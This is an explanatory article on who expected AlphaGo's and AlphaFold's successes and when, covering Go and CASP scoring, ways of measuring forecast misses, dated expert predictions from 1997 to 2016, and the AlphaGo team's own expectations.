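# Who was surprised by AlphaGo and AlphaFold, and what the missed forecasts show

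## What were the two milestones, and how can surprise be measured?

DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, built both AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation. In 2020 the second version of AlphaFold predicted protein structures about as accurately as laboratory experiments can determine them. People often describe both results as a decade or more early. In the anniversary essay *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), writes that the Go victory came "a decade before many experts thought possible". Checking such a claim requires a record of what people expected, which is much poorer than the record of results.

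### Go and AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A stone or connected group of stones is captured and removed when enemy stones fill every empty intersection next to it. At the end, each player scores one point for every empty intersection in their territory and one for every stone they captured. Black moves first, an advantage worth about 7 points according to the British Go Association's *How to Play*, so White receives roughly that many points in compensation when the players are equally strong.

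Go is hard for a computer because there are far too many possible continuations to search, and because it is difficult to tell from an unfinished position who is ahead. In chess, counting the remaining pieces gives a fair first estimate, but Go has no equally simple count. DeepMind addressed both problems with neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples. The team trained a "policy network" on 30 million moves from human games until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time, then improved it through games between versions of itself (Silver and Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo*). They also used such games to train a "value network", which estimates who will win from a given position. To choose a move, the program uses both networks in a tree search. It simulates many continuations from the current position, favouring moves that the policy network rates highly and that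 have done well in earlier simulations. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program scores it with the value network and a quick playout to the end of the game, then counts that score for or against every move on the path. The policy network reduces the number of moves the program considers at each position, while the value network reduces how far ahead it has to search. After all the simulations, the program plays the move with the best record.

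Go players measure strength in grades. Amateurs start at around 30 kyu and progress down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan to 7 dan. One amateur grade is worth about one handicap stone, a free stone for the weaker player at the start. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan, on which each step is worth perhaps a quarter to a third of a stone. An amateur 6 dan and a professional 6 dan therefore differ considerably in strength, but much of the writing about computer Go gives a dan rank without the scale.

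Elo ratings, which are fitted to game results, are a finer measure. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. If one player's rating is higher by *d*, that player's chance of winning under the standard formula is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a gap of 200 points gives about 75%. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, a later DeepMind paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, rates the AlphaGo of October 2015 at 3,144 and the AlphaGo that met Lee Sedol at 3,739, so the newer version should win about 97 games in 100. However, those ratings come from games among programs. The European Go Database, which rates people, sets an average amateur 1 dan at about 2100 and provisionally sets a professional 9 dan at 2940, but a gap of one point may not mean the same thing on both lists.

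### Protein structures and CASP

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often hundreds of them, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. There are twenty standard kinds of amino acid, so biologists can write the chain as a string of letters. Reading the string is easy, but determining the shape by experiment can take years. Since the string largely determines the shape, a computer should in principle be able to work out the positions of the atoms from the letters. This is the structure prediction problem, which many people call "the protein folding problem", though that name also covers the separate question of how the chain reaches its final shape.

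In the early 1990s some researchers thought they were close to solving protein structure prediction. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, suspect that part of the reported success was "postdiction", meaning that the predictors already knew the structures. John Moult of the University of Maryland and others set up CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in 1994 to rule this out. Every two years the organisers collect proteins whose structures are unpublished or not quite solved, and release only the sequences. Teams typically have three weeks to submit models, and automatic servers have 72 hours (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). Independent assessors, who see only a number for each team, then compare the models with the experimental structures.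 CASP is very useful for studying forecasts because it is decades older than AlphaFold and DeepMind did not choose the targets or assess the models.

CASP's main accuracy score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. A computer lays the predicted chain over the experimental one and compares the position of one particular carbon atom in each amino acid. It finds the percentage of these atoms within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their experimental positions, then within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, and averages the four percentages. A prediction with 40, 60, 80 and 100% of its atoms within those distances would score 70.

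In the rough key given by Lupas and colleagues, a largely random model scores about 20. At about 50, the overall fold is right but the details are unreliable. At about 70, the model is accurate both as a whole and in its parts. Kryshtafovych and colleagues expect experimental error to keep even excellent models near 90, and they count anything above that as competitive with experiment, at least for the protein's backbone. Lupas and colleagues rate models above 95 as accurate as those built from experimental data, but they also place a median of 92.4 in the range of experimental structures. Because there is no sharp threshold at the top of the scale, two careful people could disagree about the year in which somebody "solved" the problem.

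The main dates are these:

- **5–9 October 2015:** AlphaGo beats Fan Hui, the European champion and a professional 2 dan, by 5 games to 0, behind closed doors in London.
- **27 January 2016:** DeepMind announces that result.
- **March 2016:** AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, a professional 9 dan, by 4 games to 1 in Seoul.
- **2018:** The first AlphaFold enters CASP13, the thirteenth round, and comes first, with the best model for about a third of the targets.
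- **30 November 2020:** The organisers release the outcome of CASP14 in CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020). AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on about two thirds of the targets, with a median of 92.4.

### Insiders and outside experts

An insider here is someone at the developing laboratory who can see its unpublished results. An outside expert knows the field well but sees only what is published. The distinction is about access, not skill. DeepMind announced the result 110 days after Fan Hui's last game against AlphaGo. Until then, an outside expert could be as able as anyone at DeepMind and still be relying on out-of-date information.

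A few people fit neither description. Fan Hui knew the result in October. In August 2020, months before the conference, the CASP assessors were looking at astonishing models from "group 427" without yet knowing whose they were. It makes sense to count such a person's view as an outside expert's only until the day they saw the evidence.

### Three measures of a miss

A forecast miss is the gap between a forecast and the outcome, and the most familiar way to measure it is in years. An expert who forecast 2026 for something that happened in 2016 was ten years out. This measure only works if everyone agrees on which event counts as the outcome. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. An expert who forecast "better than any human" for 2026 was therefore nine years out by Grace's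 date, but ten if the 2016 match against Lee Sedol counts. A forecast of "at least ten years" has no upper end, so it gives only a minimum error.

Surprise can also be measured as a score error, which is the actual score on a fixed date minus the forecast score. CASP suits this well because every team faces the same targets in the same summer. But a point can be harder to gain at some parts of the scale than at others, and the targets change between rounds. AlQuraishi (2018), a computational biologist, cautions in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, a commentary written just after that round, that the hardest class of targets varies in difficulty from one CASP to another.

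One way to measure surprise without using forecasts is to calculate how far a development is from the previous trend. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how technologies advance, expresses this distance in years. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by 2 a year, and a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took 5, so the development is 95 years ahead of trend. AI Impacts counts anything more than ten years ahead as a discontinuity.

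The result depends heavily on which trend is used for earlier progress. Researchers at AI Impacts use their judgement to decide whether that progress was linear or exponential and in which year the trend began. They separately mark the cases in which they think progress clearly departed from an established trend. When the old trend was almost flat, the method divides by a number close to zero, so a modest gain counts as centuries of progress at the old rate.

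An invented example shows how much these measures' results can differ. On two tests, A and B, the best score in 2020 is 50 and has been rising by 2 points a year. The forecaster for test A thinks the known methods are exhausted, while the forecaster for test B expects a breakthrough.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for 2025 | 52 | 74 |
| Actual score in 2025 | 60 | 84 |
| Year in which the forecaster expected that score | 2040 | 2027 |
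| Years of error | 15 | 2 |
| Score error in 2025 | 8 points | 10 points |
| Distance from the previous trend | 0 years | 12 years |

The two misses look about the same size in points, but the miss on test A is much larger in years. The score on test A kept rising at its old pace, when the forecaster had expected it to stall. On test B, progress did jump, and the forecaster came very close to predicting it. So we can't infer that progress jumped from the fact that experts were ten years out, or infer from a jump that experts failed to predict it.

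### What counts as evidence of an expectation

The best evidence is a dated forecast, meaning a written statement made before the result that specifies an event or a score and when to expect it. AlQuraishi's 2018 commentary estimated that, if the trend continued, the mean GDT_TS would reach about 85 in perhaps four years, and that the problem could then be called solved as far as the overall shape of the chain was concerned. AlQuraishi added that there was no real reason to believe the trend would continue. Even a forecast this explicit is easy to misread. After CASP14, some people quoted it as a correct prediction, but AlQuraishi (2020), in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, flatly disagreed because the result had come two years sooner and at a much higher accuracy.

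Bets rank next. People think more carefully when money is at stake, and a bet has a date and terms. But it shows little about what the bettor believed. Someone who takes an even-money bet that no program will beat a champion by 2020 has shown only that they put the chance of a program winning below one half, which could mean 45% or 1%. People also bet for fun or to make a point. Bets should still rank first for a forecaster who habitually makes careless pronouncements.

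Informal remarks are weaker evidence, because they rarely come with a probability and the speaker may have other reasons for making them. Before the match in Seoul, Lee Sedol said "I am confident that I can win", but a champion who has just accepted a challenge would be expected to say that. Second-hand reports, such as the winning side's summaries of what other people had believed, are as weak or weaker. When Silver and Hassabis announced the Fan Hui result, they wrote that experts had predicted at least another ten years, but they named no expert. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) likewise described the feat as "previously thought to be at least a decade away" in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the scientific paper behind the announcement.

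Recollections after success rank last as evidence of surprise because of hindsight bias, the tendency to exaggerate afterwards how much one knew beforehand. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants stated their expectations, learned the outcome and then tried to recall what they had expected. Their recall shifted towards the outcome, even though they rated that outcome less foreseeable afterwards than before. Feeling sure of a memory does not prevent the bias. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who thought a scenario was new gave its true outcome an average probability of 43%. The figure was about 11 points higher when they knew the scenario, and about 25 points higher when they said they remembered their earlier answers exactly, though only 36 responses fell into that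 last group. The bias does not require vanity or bad faith, and *Can knowledge of election results change recall of our predictions?* describes the evidence for motives as a cause as generally weak.

AlQuraishi also remembers thinking in 2018 that scores above 90 for most targets would take another ten years, though he admits he never wrote this down. Hindsight bias would have pulled that memory towards the actual result. Because the remembered forecast is instead far from the result and reflects poorly on his forecasting, it deserves more trust than most recollections.

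Insiders usually recall expecting success, but most of the evidence about what people at DeepMind expected comes from interviews and essays that followed the victories. Hassabis, writing ten years after Seoul, recalls having known "the moment we won the match" that the technology was ready for science. His recollection may well be accurate, but readers can't check it. Such accounts also suffer from a selection effect, because few journalists go back to ask a team how confident it was about a project that failed.

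A few insider documents do have earlier dates. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014), by two DeepMind researchers and two co-authors from Google Brain and the University of Toronto, appeared ten months before the Fan Hui match. Their network chose the expert's move in 55% of positions, as often as a human 6 dan would. Without any search, it played about as well as a leading program that simulated two million positions per move. The paper records what the team could already do, which is not quite the same as what it expected. Any outside expert could also have read the paper in December 2014.

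## What did people outside DeepMind expect of computer Go?

Long before DeepMind existed, people were guessing when a computer would beat the best Go players. Their guesses ranged from four years to more than a hundred, and only some of these people had worked on a Go program.

### Forecasts from 1997 to 2012

In 1997 IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist in Princeton and a keen Go player, told a journalist that year that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent beginner could learn to beat every existing program in a few months. When the journalist asked him again in 2016, for a *New York Times* article reprinted in the Deccan Herald, Hut said he had been "way off". He knew the game well, but he was answering a reporter's question about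 a field outside his own.

Other people were much less pessimistic in 1997. In August, players of the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, put the chance of a computer becoming Go champion before 2020 at about 60%, according to the mailing list message *Re: Computers and games* (Finney, 1997). Finney took this to mean that it probably wouldn't happen soon.

The same year, Darren Cook asked Go programmers and others when a program would reach amateur 1 dan. The best programs were then about 1 kyu, one grade below, according to computer-go.info. John Tromp, a researcher who played at about that level, found the answers too optimistic and offered to bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. Cook accepted the bet for $1,000. The blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) recounts that Tromp won the deciding match in 2010 by 4 games to 0, but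 lost a rematch by 3 games to 1 to a Japanese program called Zen in January 2012, about a year after the bet's deadline.

David Levy, a former Scottish chess champion who spent most of his life working on computer games, had a better record than any of them. He had correctly predicted that a program would first beat the reigning chess champion in 1997. For Go, he repeatedly said it would take until about 2035. He gave his reasons in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, written a month before the match in Seoul. Strong Go players often can't explain why one position is better than another, so Levy didn't see how programmers could get that knowledge from them and put it into a program. AlphaGo avoided the difficulty by learning from examples of expert play. The 2035 forecast comes from Levy's own recollection, but he probably didn't invent it, since it makes him look wrong.

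In 2007, Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's builders, correctly predicted that a Go machine of world-champion strength could be built within ten years, but wrongly expected it to rely on the intensive search that had worked in chess. He also had a hunch that Monte Carlo methods, which judge a position by playing many partly random games from it to the end, "won't play a significant role", but AlphaGo's tree search was a Monte Carlo method. *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go* (Shriver, 2007) started a mailing-list discussion in which one Go programmer wrote that Hsu's hunch made him less credible, while another participant thought it accurate.

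By 2011 Monte Carlo programs were improving fast. Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extended the trend and calculated that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. A player in the forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS* guessed "maybe 10 years" from the same progress. In Althofer's thread *Provocative Question*, an amateur of only 5 kyu guessed about five years at least.

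The best-known outside forecast from this period is a show of hands at the Association for Computing Machinery's celebration of Alan Turing's centenary in June 2012. The association expected 33 winners of its Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, to attend. During a panel discussion, Ken Thompson, the inventor of the Unix operating system and a pioneer of computer chess, was the first to be asked when computers would master Go. He recalled that at a computer chess championship around 1980, somebody asked the participants when a machine would beat the world champion. He said everyone but him had been far too optimistic. He had predicted 2011, and Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997.

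The moderator then asked for a show of hands on Go, counting down in steps of ten years. A fair number of people chose ten years. Only one man raised his hand for less than ten, and the audience laughed. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol three years and nine months later.

Viewers of the recording disagree about what the hands meant. The moderator didn't make clear whether "ten years" meant "in about ten years" or "within ten years". Someone who expected five could have raised a hand at ten, taking it to mean "within", and then lowered it at "less than ten", taking that to mean almost immediately. Many people never raised a hand. Counting down from high numbers may also have pulled the answers upwards, and Thompson's warning and the laughter probably discouraged people from naming an early date. Most of the audience were also eminent in other parts of computer science. The episode is good evidence that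 a short forecast sounded silly in that room, but weak evidence of which year the people there would have given in private.

### The trend: five years or ten?

In 2012, anyone could have calculated a more careful forecast from the Go program Zen's past ranks. Zen played on KGS, a Go website that ranks players by their results. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* gives its rank as 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. At one stone per amateur grade, that was a gain of four stones in three years. A common estimate of the longer-run pace was one stone a year.

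The forecast also depends on the distance from amateur 5 dan to the top. Amateur 7 dan is two stones above amateur 5 dan and roughly level with professional 1 dan. The eight steps from there to professional 9 dan are a quarter to a third of a stone each, or 2 to 2.7 stones in total. The whole gap is therefore 4 to 4.7 stones, and a program that gained one stone a year would close it in 2016 or 2017. In March 2012, Zen beat a leading professional with a four-stone handicap, which supports the estimate.

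Small changes to the assumptions move the date by years. A forecaster could easily treat each professional dan as a whole stone, like an amateur dan, which would make the gap two stones plus eight and the forecast ten years. Several readers of the 2012 blog post also questioned Zen's rank, arguing that 5 dan on KGS was worth only about 3 dan in European tournaments. One of them suggested that quick online games made programs look stronger than they were, because people, unlike programs, blunder when they are short of time. Lowering Zen's rank by two grades adds two years to the forecast.

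Progress soon slowed, which made its rate the largest uncertainty. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (2015) rated Go programs at only amateur 5 or 6 dan in a poster for a May 2015 event. Martin Müller (2015), who works on Go programs at the University of Alberta, described a contest that year in which Zen still received four stones against professionals, the same handicap as in 2012. If programs had gained one stone in those three years, about the most consistent with their ranks, they would need another twelve years to gain the remaining four stones.

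| Assumptions | Gap in stones | Stones gained per year | Year the gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen's 2012 rank at face value | 4–4.7 | 1 | 2016–17 |
| Zen's 2012 rank lowered by two grades | 6–6.7 | 1 | 2018–19 |
| Each professional dan counted as a whole stone, from 2012 | 10 | 1 | 2022 |
| Four stones left in 2015, at the 2012–15 pace | 4 | 1/3 | 2027 |

The first row turned out to be right, but nobody could have known in 2015 to trust it over the others. The steady long-run trend behind it was doubtful. Grace reports a warning from David Fotland, who wrote the program Many Faces of Go, that ratings from before programs played on KGS are poor because the programs rarely entered human tournaments. For example, if the best programs were 1 kyu in 1997 and Zen was 1 dan in 2009, as the ranks mentioned earlier suggest, programs had improved by only one grade in twelve years.

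Progress had also stalled before. According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, improvement had slowed by 2006, and the best programs couldn't make good use of faster processors. Then Monte Carlo tree search led to rapid improvement again. A forecaster in 2014 could have read that history as a reason to expect another burst of progress, or as a sign that Monte Carlo search had reached its limit and someone would first have to invent its successor.

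### Forecasts from 2014 and early 2015

In 2014 Alan Levinovitz interviewed Rémi Coulom for *Wired*. Coulom had written Crazy Stone, one of the two strongest Go programs, and had helped develop Monte Carlo tree search. He thought it would take perhaps ten years for a program to win without a handicap, but added that he didn't like making predictions.

Few outsiders knew computer Go better than Coulom, and his ten-year estimate fits the evidence he had. Crazy Stone beat a professional by 2.5 points with a four-stone handicap in March 2013, and beat another by the same margin with the same handicap in March 2014. Closing the four-stone gap in ten years would require gaining 0.4 of a stone a year, which was if anything optimistic for a program that had apparently not improved in the previous year.

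The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar date in his book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014. He wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year and that, if this continued, they might beat the world champion in about a decade. That rate and that date are hard to reconcile, because ten years at one stone a year implies a gap of ten stones, more than twice what the handicap games suggested. Counting professional grades as whole stones would produce that figure, though Bostrom may have reached it another way.

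Jonathan Schaeffer, a University of Alberta computer scientist whose program Chinook had solved draughts, was more hopeful but gave no date. In 2014, he, Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto acknowledged in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* that progress had slowed over the previous few years. Schaeffer still thought it plausible that a computer would soon beat the top players. He said that ten years earlier he had thought this wouldn't happen in his lifetime.

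Michael Bowling, also at Alberta, gave the shortest expert forecast of these years. He had led the team that essentially solved a two-player form of poker. At an AI conference in early 2015, Miles Brundage, a researcher who studies AI policy and forecasting, asked him how long it would be before a program played Go better than any human, and Bowling answered five years at most. Brundage published this second-hand account only after DeepMind had announced the win over Fan Hui, when the forecast already looked good. However, Brundage also says that he and others had publicly called Coulom too pessimistic well before the announcement.

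Brundage also relayed a recollection from Alex Champandard, who works on AI for games. At a gathering about a year before, game-AI experts had generally agreed that Go programs would improve faster if Google or a similar organization made a concerted effort. Zen had a lead programmer and a colleague who handled the networking, and the program ran on four PCs. Coulom and Bostrom may have been forecasting what teams of that size would achieve, and neither said how a large company's involvement would change the date he predicted.

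### What professionals made of the Fan Hui games

On 27 January 2016, DeepMind released five of AlphaGo's games and announced a date for its match against Lee Sedol in Seoul. Most of the Go professionals who commented were astonished by how well AlphaGo had played, but still expected Lee to win.

Myungwan Kim, a professional 9 dan, told the American Go E-Journal (2016) that AlphaGo might beat him but that he didn't think it could beat Lee. He thought professionals varied their moves more than AlphaGo did in response to small differences elsewhere on the board. Younggil An, a professional 8 dan, listed several other weaknesses, including poor judgement of moves whose consequences appear much later. The critics also complained that AlphaGo followed standard patterns and lacked creativity.

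*Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, in Scientific American, includes predictions that *Nature* collected on the day of the announcement. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance. Schaeffer said he would bet on the human, because AlphaGo was like a child prodigy without much experience, but he thought it could beat the top players "within a year or two". It did so at least ten months sooner than he predicted.

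Lee Sedol, who went on to lose the match 4–1, was the most confident. On 22 February he predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1 (Youkyung Lee, Associated Press, 2016, *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*). He thought that in October AlphaGo had been slightly weaker than he was and that it hadn't had enough time to improve since, though in a year or two the result would be hard to guess. By the eve of the match he was a little more nervous and thought he would probably not win all five games (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*).

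His mistake was his assumption about time. A human professional might not improve measurably in five months, but AlphaGo kept training throughout. Haikara, who interviewed a member of the AlphaGo team for the University of Toronto, mentions estimates that gave the program a 5 to 10% chance in each game. Even at 10% a game, its chance of winning at least three games out of five would have been below 1%.

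Those estimates may have been fairly accurate for the October program. Under the Elo formula, a player with a 5 to 10% chance of winning is about 380 to 510 points weaker than the opponent. DeepMind later rated the March version, which Lee faced, 595 points above the October version. On those figures, the March version was about 85 to 215 points stronger than Lee and should have won 62 to 77% of its games against him. The calculation is rough, because ratings from games among programs may exaggerate the gain against people. But it shows that a professional could have judged the published games correctly and still predicted the wrong winner.

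After the second game of the match, one of the professional commentators said that AlphaGo had previously been strong in the middle and at the end of a game, and was now strong in the opening too (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*).

Just before the match, the French computer scientists Marie-Liesse Cauwet and Olivier Teytaud reported in CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* the view that a stronger player than Fan Hui would have comfortably beaten the program in October. DeepMind's engineers agreed, they wrote, but maintained that the current program was much stronger. Cauwet and Teytaud concluded that DeepMind's optimistic prediction might prove reliable, since only DeepMind could test the program.

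The public on forecasting websites did better than most of the professionals. On the day before the first game, the combined forecast on Good Judgment Open, where anyone can register and post probabilities, gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, and Metaculus, a similar site, gave it 64%. Both forecasts had been fairly stable since early February. Studying the games could make a person's forecast worse. One participant on Good Judgment Open settled on 20% after reading Kim's analysis and another by the British player Jon Diamond. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later recalled that superforecasters, generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had also been at about 20%. The overall figures neither support nor rule out his recollection, because both sites combined superforecasters' predictions with everyone else's.

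### Where "a decade early" comes from

A version of the claim was circulating before AlphaGo existed. The website Big Think summarised Levinovitz's *Wired* feature with the words "Experts predict", and put computer dominance in Go "at least 10 years out". Big Think had turned one programmer's hesitant estimate, Coulom's "perhaps ten", into a minimum predicted by experts in general.

DeepMind later made similar claims without naming the forecasters. In January 2016, "Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search" said that AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui had been thought to be a decade away. It was the first win by a program against any professional in an even game on the full-sized board. When Hassabis summed up the Seoul match in March, he said that the defeat of Lee Sedol had come "a decade earlier than many predicted". These are different forecasts, because anyone who thought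 that the first win over a professional was ten years off must have expected the defeat of a champion to come later still.

Other people repeated the ten-year figure. The day after the announcement, Conn (2016) wrote in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* that most AI researchers had expected the wait to be close to a decade, and quoted the researcher Victoria Krakovna saying much the same. In 2021, *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* described the figure as "the consensus within the expert community". The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still says that experts in computer games expected top-level play to be at least ten years away.

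Toby Manning, treasurer of the British Go Association and referee of the Fan Hui match, told *Nature* that Go players had felt it would take "another 10 years or so". But he was speaking after the result, and reports of what Go players had believed differ. Youkyung Lee wrote that the Go community had expected to wait a few generations, while a picture caption in the same article gives the experts' prediction as a decade.

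The forecasts themselves are better evidence. Measured against March 2016, the main ones compare as follows:

| Forecaster | How the view reached the public | Date implied | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut, 1997 | Press interview | 2097 or later | At least 81 years too late |
| Levy, from the 1990s | His own account in 2016 | About 2035 | About 19 years too late |
| Hsu, 2007 | Magazine article | 2017 at the latest | None |
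| Yamashita, 2011 | Extrapolation of the trend | 2015 | 1 year too early |
| Coulom, 2014 | Press interview | About 2024 | About 8 years too late |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Book, on condition that the trend continued | About 2024 | About 8 years too late |
| Bowling, 2015 | Conversation, which Brundage reported in 2016 | 2020 at the latest | None |

Coulom's and Bostrom's forecasts match the familiar claim that AlphaGo came "a decade early", though that figure is rounded up. Both forecasts date from 2014, and AlphaGo beat them by about eight years. Levy's forecast and Schaeffer's earlier pessimism show that DeepMind didn't invent the doubters. But Hsu, Yamashita and Bowling all gave dates that were right or nearly right, so describing the doubt as a "consensus" leaves them out.

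Before the match in Seoul, Brundage said he knew of no rigorous attempt to collect expert opinion on the future of computer Go. He thought the claims that experts had expected victory to take another decade arguably rested on cherry-picked remarks. Without a proper poll, nobody can tell whether Coulom's view or Bowling's was more common among people who knew the field.

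## What did the AlphaGo team expect, and when?

Nobody held a proper poll inside DeepMind either. The closest thing was a show of fingers just before the match in Seoul. The other evidence from the time is mainly a research paper from December 2014 and a few interviews from early 2016. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, and several colleagues have given much fuller accounts, but only after they knew the result.

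### A research question and a bet

Silver started working on computer Go in about 2003 and made it the subject of his PhD. He returned to the game at DeepMind because deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, offered a new approach. He recalls in Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers* that the project began by asking whether a network could tell who was going to win, or pick a good move, from the pattern of stones alone. The best programs of the time judged a position by playing it out thousands of times.

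According to Hurley's *Where does AlphaGo go now?* (2025), Google dates the start of the project to 2013, when Silver was working with Aja Huang, another DeepMind researcher. Chris Maddison, then a master's student, joined as an intern in the summer of 2014. TrustMeBro's *How an intern helped build the AI that shook the world* (2026), which rewords part of an anniversary interview in *New Scientist*, reports that he was persuaded by an argument from Ilya Sutskever of Google Brain, Google's other AI group. Sutskever reasoned that if an expert can pick the best move in half a second, the choice takes about as long as the visual part of the brain needs to process an image once. Neural networks had already shown in ImageNet, an image recognition competition, that they could approximate a single pass of this kind, so they should also be able to learn to pick good Go moves.

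Any outside expert who followed image recognition could have made the same argument. But a player's first instinct isn't always the best move, which is why professionals spend hours reading ahead, so the argument gave a reason to expect a program with good instincts but not a champion. Maddison was recalling a conversation from almost twelve years earlier, but the 2014 paper he wrote with Huang, Sutskever and Silver gives his memory some support. After describing the recent successes in image recognition, they suggested that deep networks might do well in other "visual" domains, such as Go.

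Even so, Silver found the first results profoundly surprising. In *David Silver*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview from shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic, he describes his surprise that a network could play so well without any search. The team made a bet on whether such a network could beat a dan-level human. A new colleague who played at that level lost to it. Silver hints that he had backed the network, but he doesn't give the date, the stakes or the number of games. The bet shows that the people closest to the work disagreed about what it could do. Deep learning in Go surprised at least some insiders as well as outsiders, but the insiders' surprise came well before January 2016.

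From then on, Silver says, he felt that reaching world-champion level was "an inevitability", and he wanted DeepMind to get there first. This is weak evidence of when he expected it, because someone can think a result inevitable and still expect to wait ten years. In hindsight, he may also remember feeling certain when he was only hopeful.

The team's next steps are better evidence of what it expected. Silver told Communications of the ACM that reaching amateur dan level with a network alone meant it was time to "hit the accelerate button", and he and Hassabis decided to expand the project. Haikara reported in *Google DeepMind's AlphaGo* that, before the match in Seoul, Maddison described how the project had grown from small to industrial scale in two years. According to Hurley, the core team never exceeded about 12 people, so much of that scale was probably hardware. In March 2016 Hassabis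 told Byford, in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*, that training AlphaGo and running tournaments between its versions took a lot of computing power, and that DeepMind couldn't have done it in that time without Google. Outside experts guessing dates in 2014 didn't know that anyone was about to put so many resources into the problem.

### What anyone could read in December 2014

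The team published its first results in a 2014 paper by Maddison and colleagues, which gave the network's design, the training method and the scores.

The researchers trained the network on 27 million positions from games on KGS. It predicted the expert's move 55% of the time, far above the 35% and 39% that strong Go programs had reached. They compared it with Huang, a 6 dan player, who scored 52% on a sample of positions, with a standard error of almost 6 percentage points.

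The comparison between networks of different sizes was probably the most useful part for a forecaster. The smallest, with three layers, beat GnuGo, a traditional program, in only 3% of games. A six-layer network won 84% and the full twelve-layer network 97%. The larger networks also did almost as well on new positions as on the ones in their training data, which Maddison and colleagues took as a sign that further improvement was possible. The expert's move was among the network's top ten moves 94% of the time, so a program searching with the network's help could ignore most of the board and rarely miss the right move.

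The network won 47% of its games against Pachi, a leading open-source Go program that used search, when Pachi played out 10,000 games before each move, and 11% when Pachi played out 100,000. The team then combined the network with a search of 100,000 playouts per move, and this version beat the network alone in 87% of games.

These percentages give a rough estimate of the combined program's strength. Under the Elo formula, an 11% score puts the network about 363 points below the stronger Pachi, and an 87% score puts the combined program about 326 points above the network. The combined program was therefore about 37 points weaker than Pachi and should have won about 45% of their games. This estimate assumes that rating gaps from different pairings add up, which is only roughly true. The team had quickly built a program comparable to a good existing one, but still far from a professional. Maddison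 and colleagues noted that a considerable gap remained between the strongest programs and the top players.

An outside expert who read the paper carefully could have concluded that the method was promising and would improve with size, but nothing in it showed that a professional would lose within a year. The team ended the paper by predicting that this line of research would lead to "considerably stronger programs", because search and neural networks both improved with more computing power. We know when these insiders made the forecast, but they didn't specify how strong the programs would become or by what year.

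The same month, *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) reported similar work at the University of Edinburgh. Its network, smaller than DeepMind's, predicted 44% of expert moves on one set of games and 41% on another. It consistently beat GNU Go and won some games against Fuego, a strong program that used search. Two groups had reached the same approach independently, which should have made it look less like a fluke.

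The team's first paper, in 2014, covers only how a network can suggest moves. The value network, which estimates the winner of a game, appeared in the January 2016 paper, so until then outsiders did not know about an important part of the system. Silver later remembered the first paper as covering both, a small mistake that makes the public evidence of 2014 sound stronger than it was.

### Choosing a date for Lee Sedol

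After AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, the team had to decide whether and when to challenge a world champion. Silver told the Lex Fridman Podcast that they looked at how fast AlphaGo was improving, estimated when it would overtake the best human, and arranged the match based on that estimate.

The ratings that DeepMind published later show how such an estimate could work. AlphaGo gained 595 points between October and March, or about 120 a month. If the October version was 380 to 510 points weaker than Lee, as the professionals' estimates implied, it would have needed about three to four months to catch him. That gives a date between mid-January and mid-February 2016, three to eight weeks before the first game. The team can't have done this exact calculation, because the professionals hadn't yet seen the games, but it had equivalent information about its own program's progress.

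The team kept scores on an internal leaderboard and had versions of AlphaGo play one another. The version that went to Seoul won more than half its games against the October version even after giving it three to four handicap stones. The seven grades from Fan Hui's professional 2 dan to 9 dan span only about two stones. Taken literally, a gain of three stones would have lifted AlphaGo from Fan Hui's level to above an ordinary 9 dan's. But games between versions can exaggerate the gain against people, and DeepMind attached a warning to ratings based on such games.

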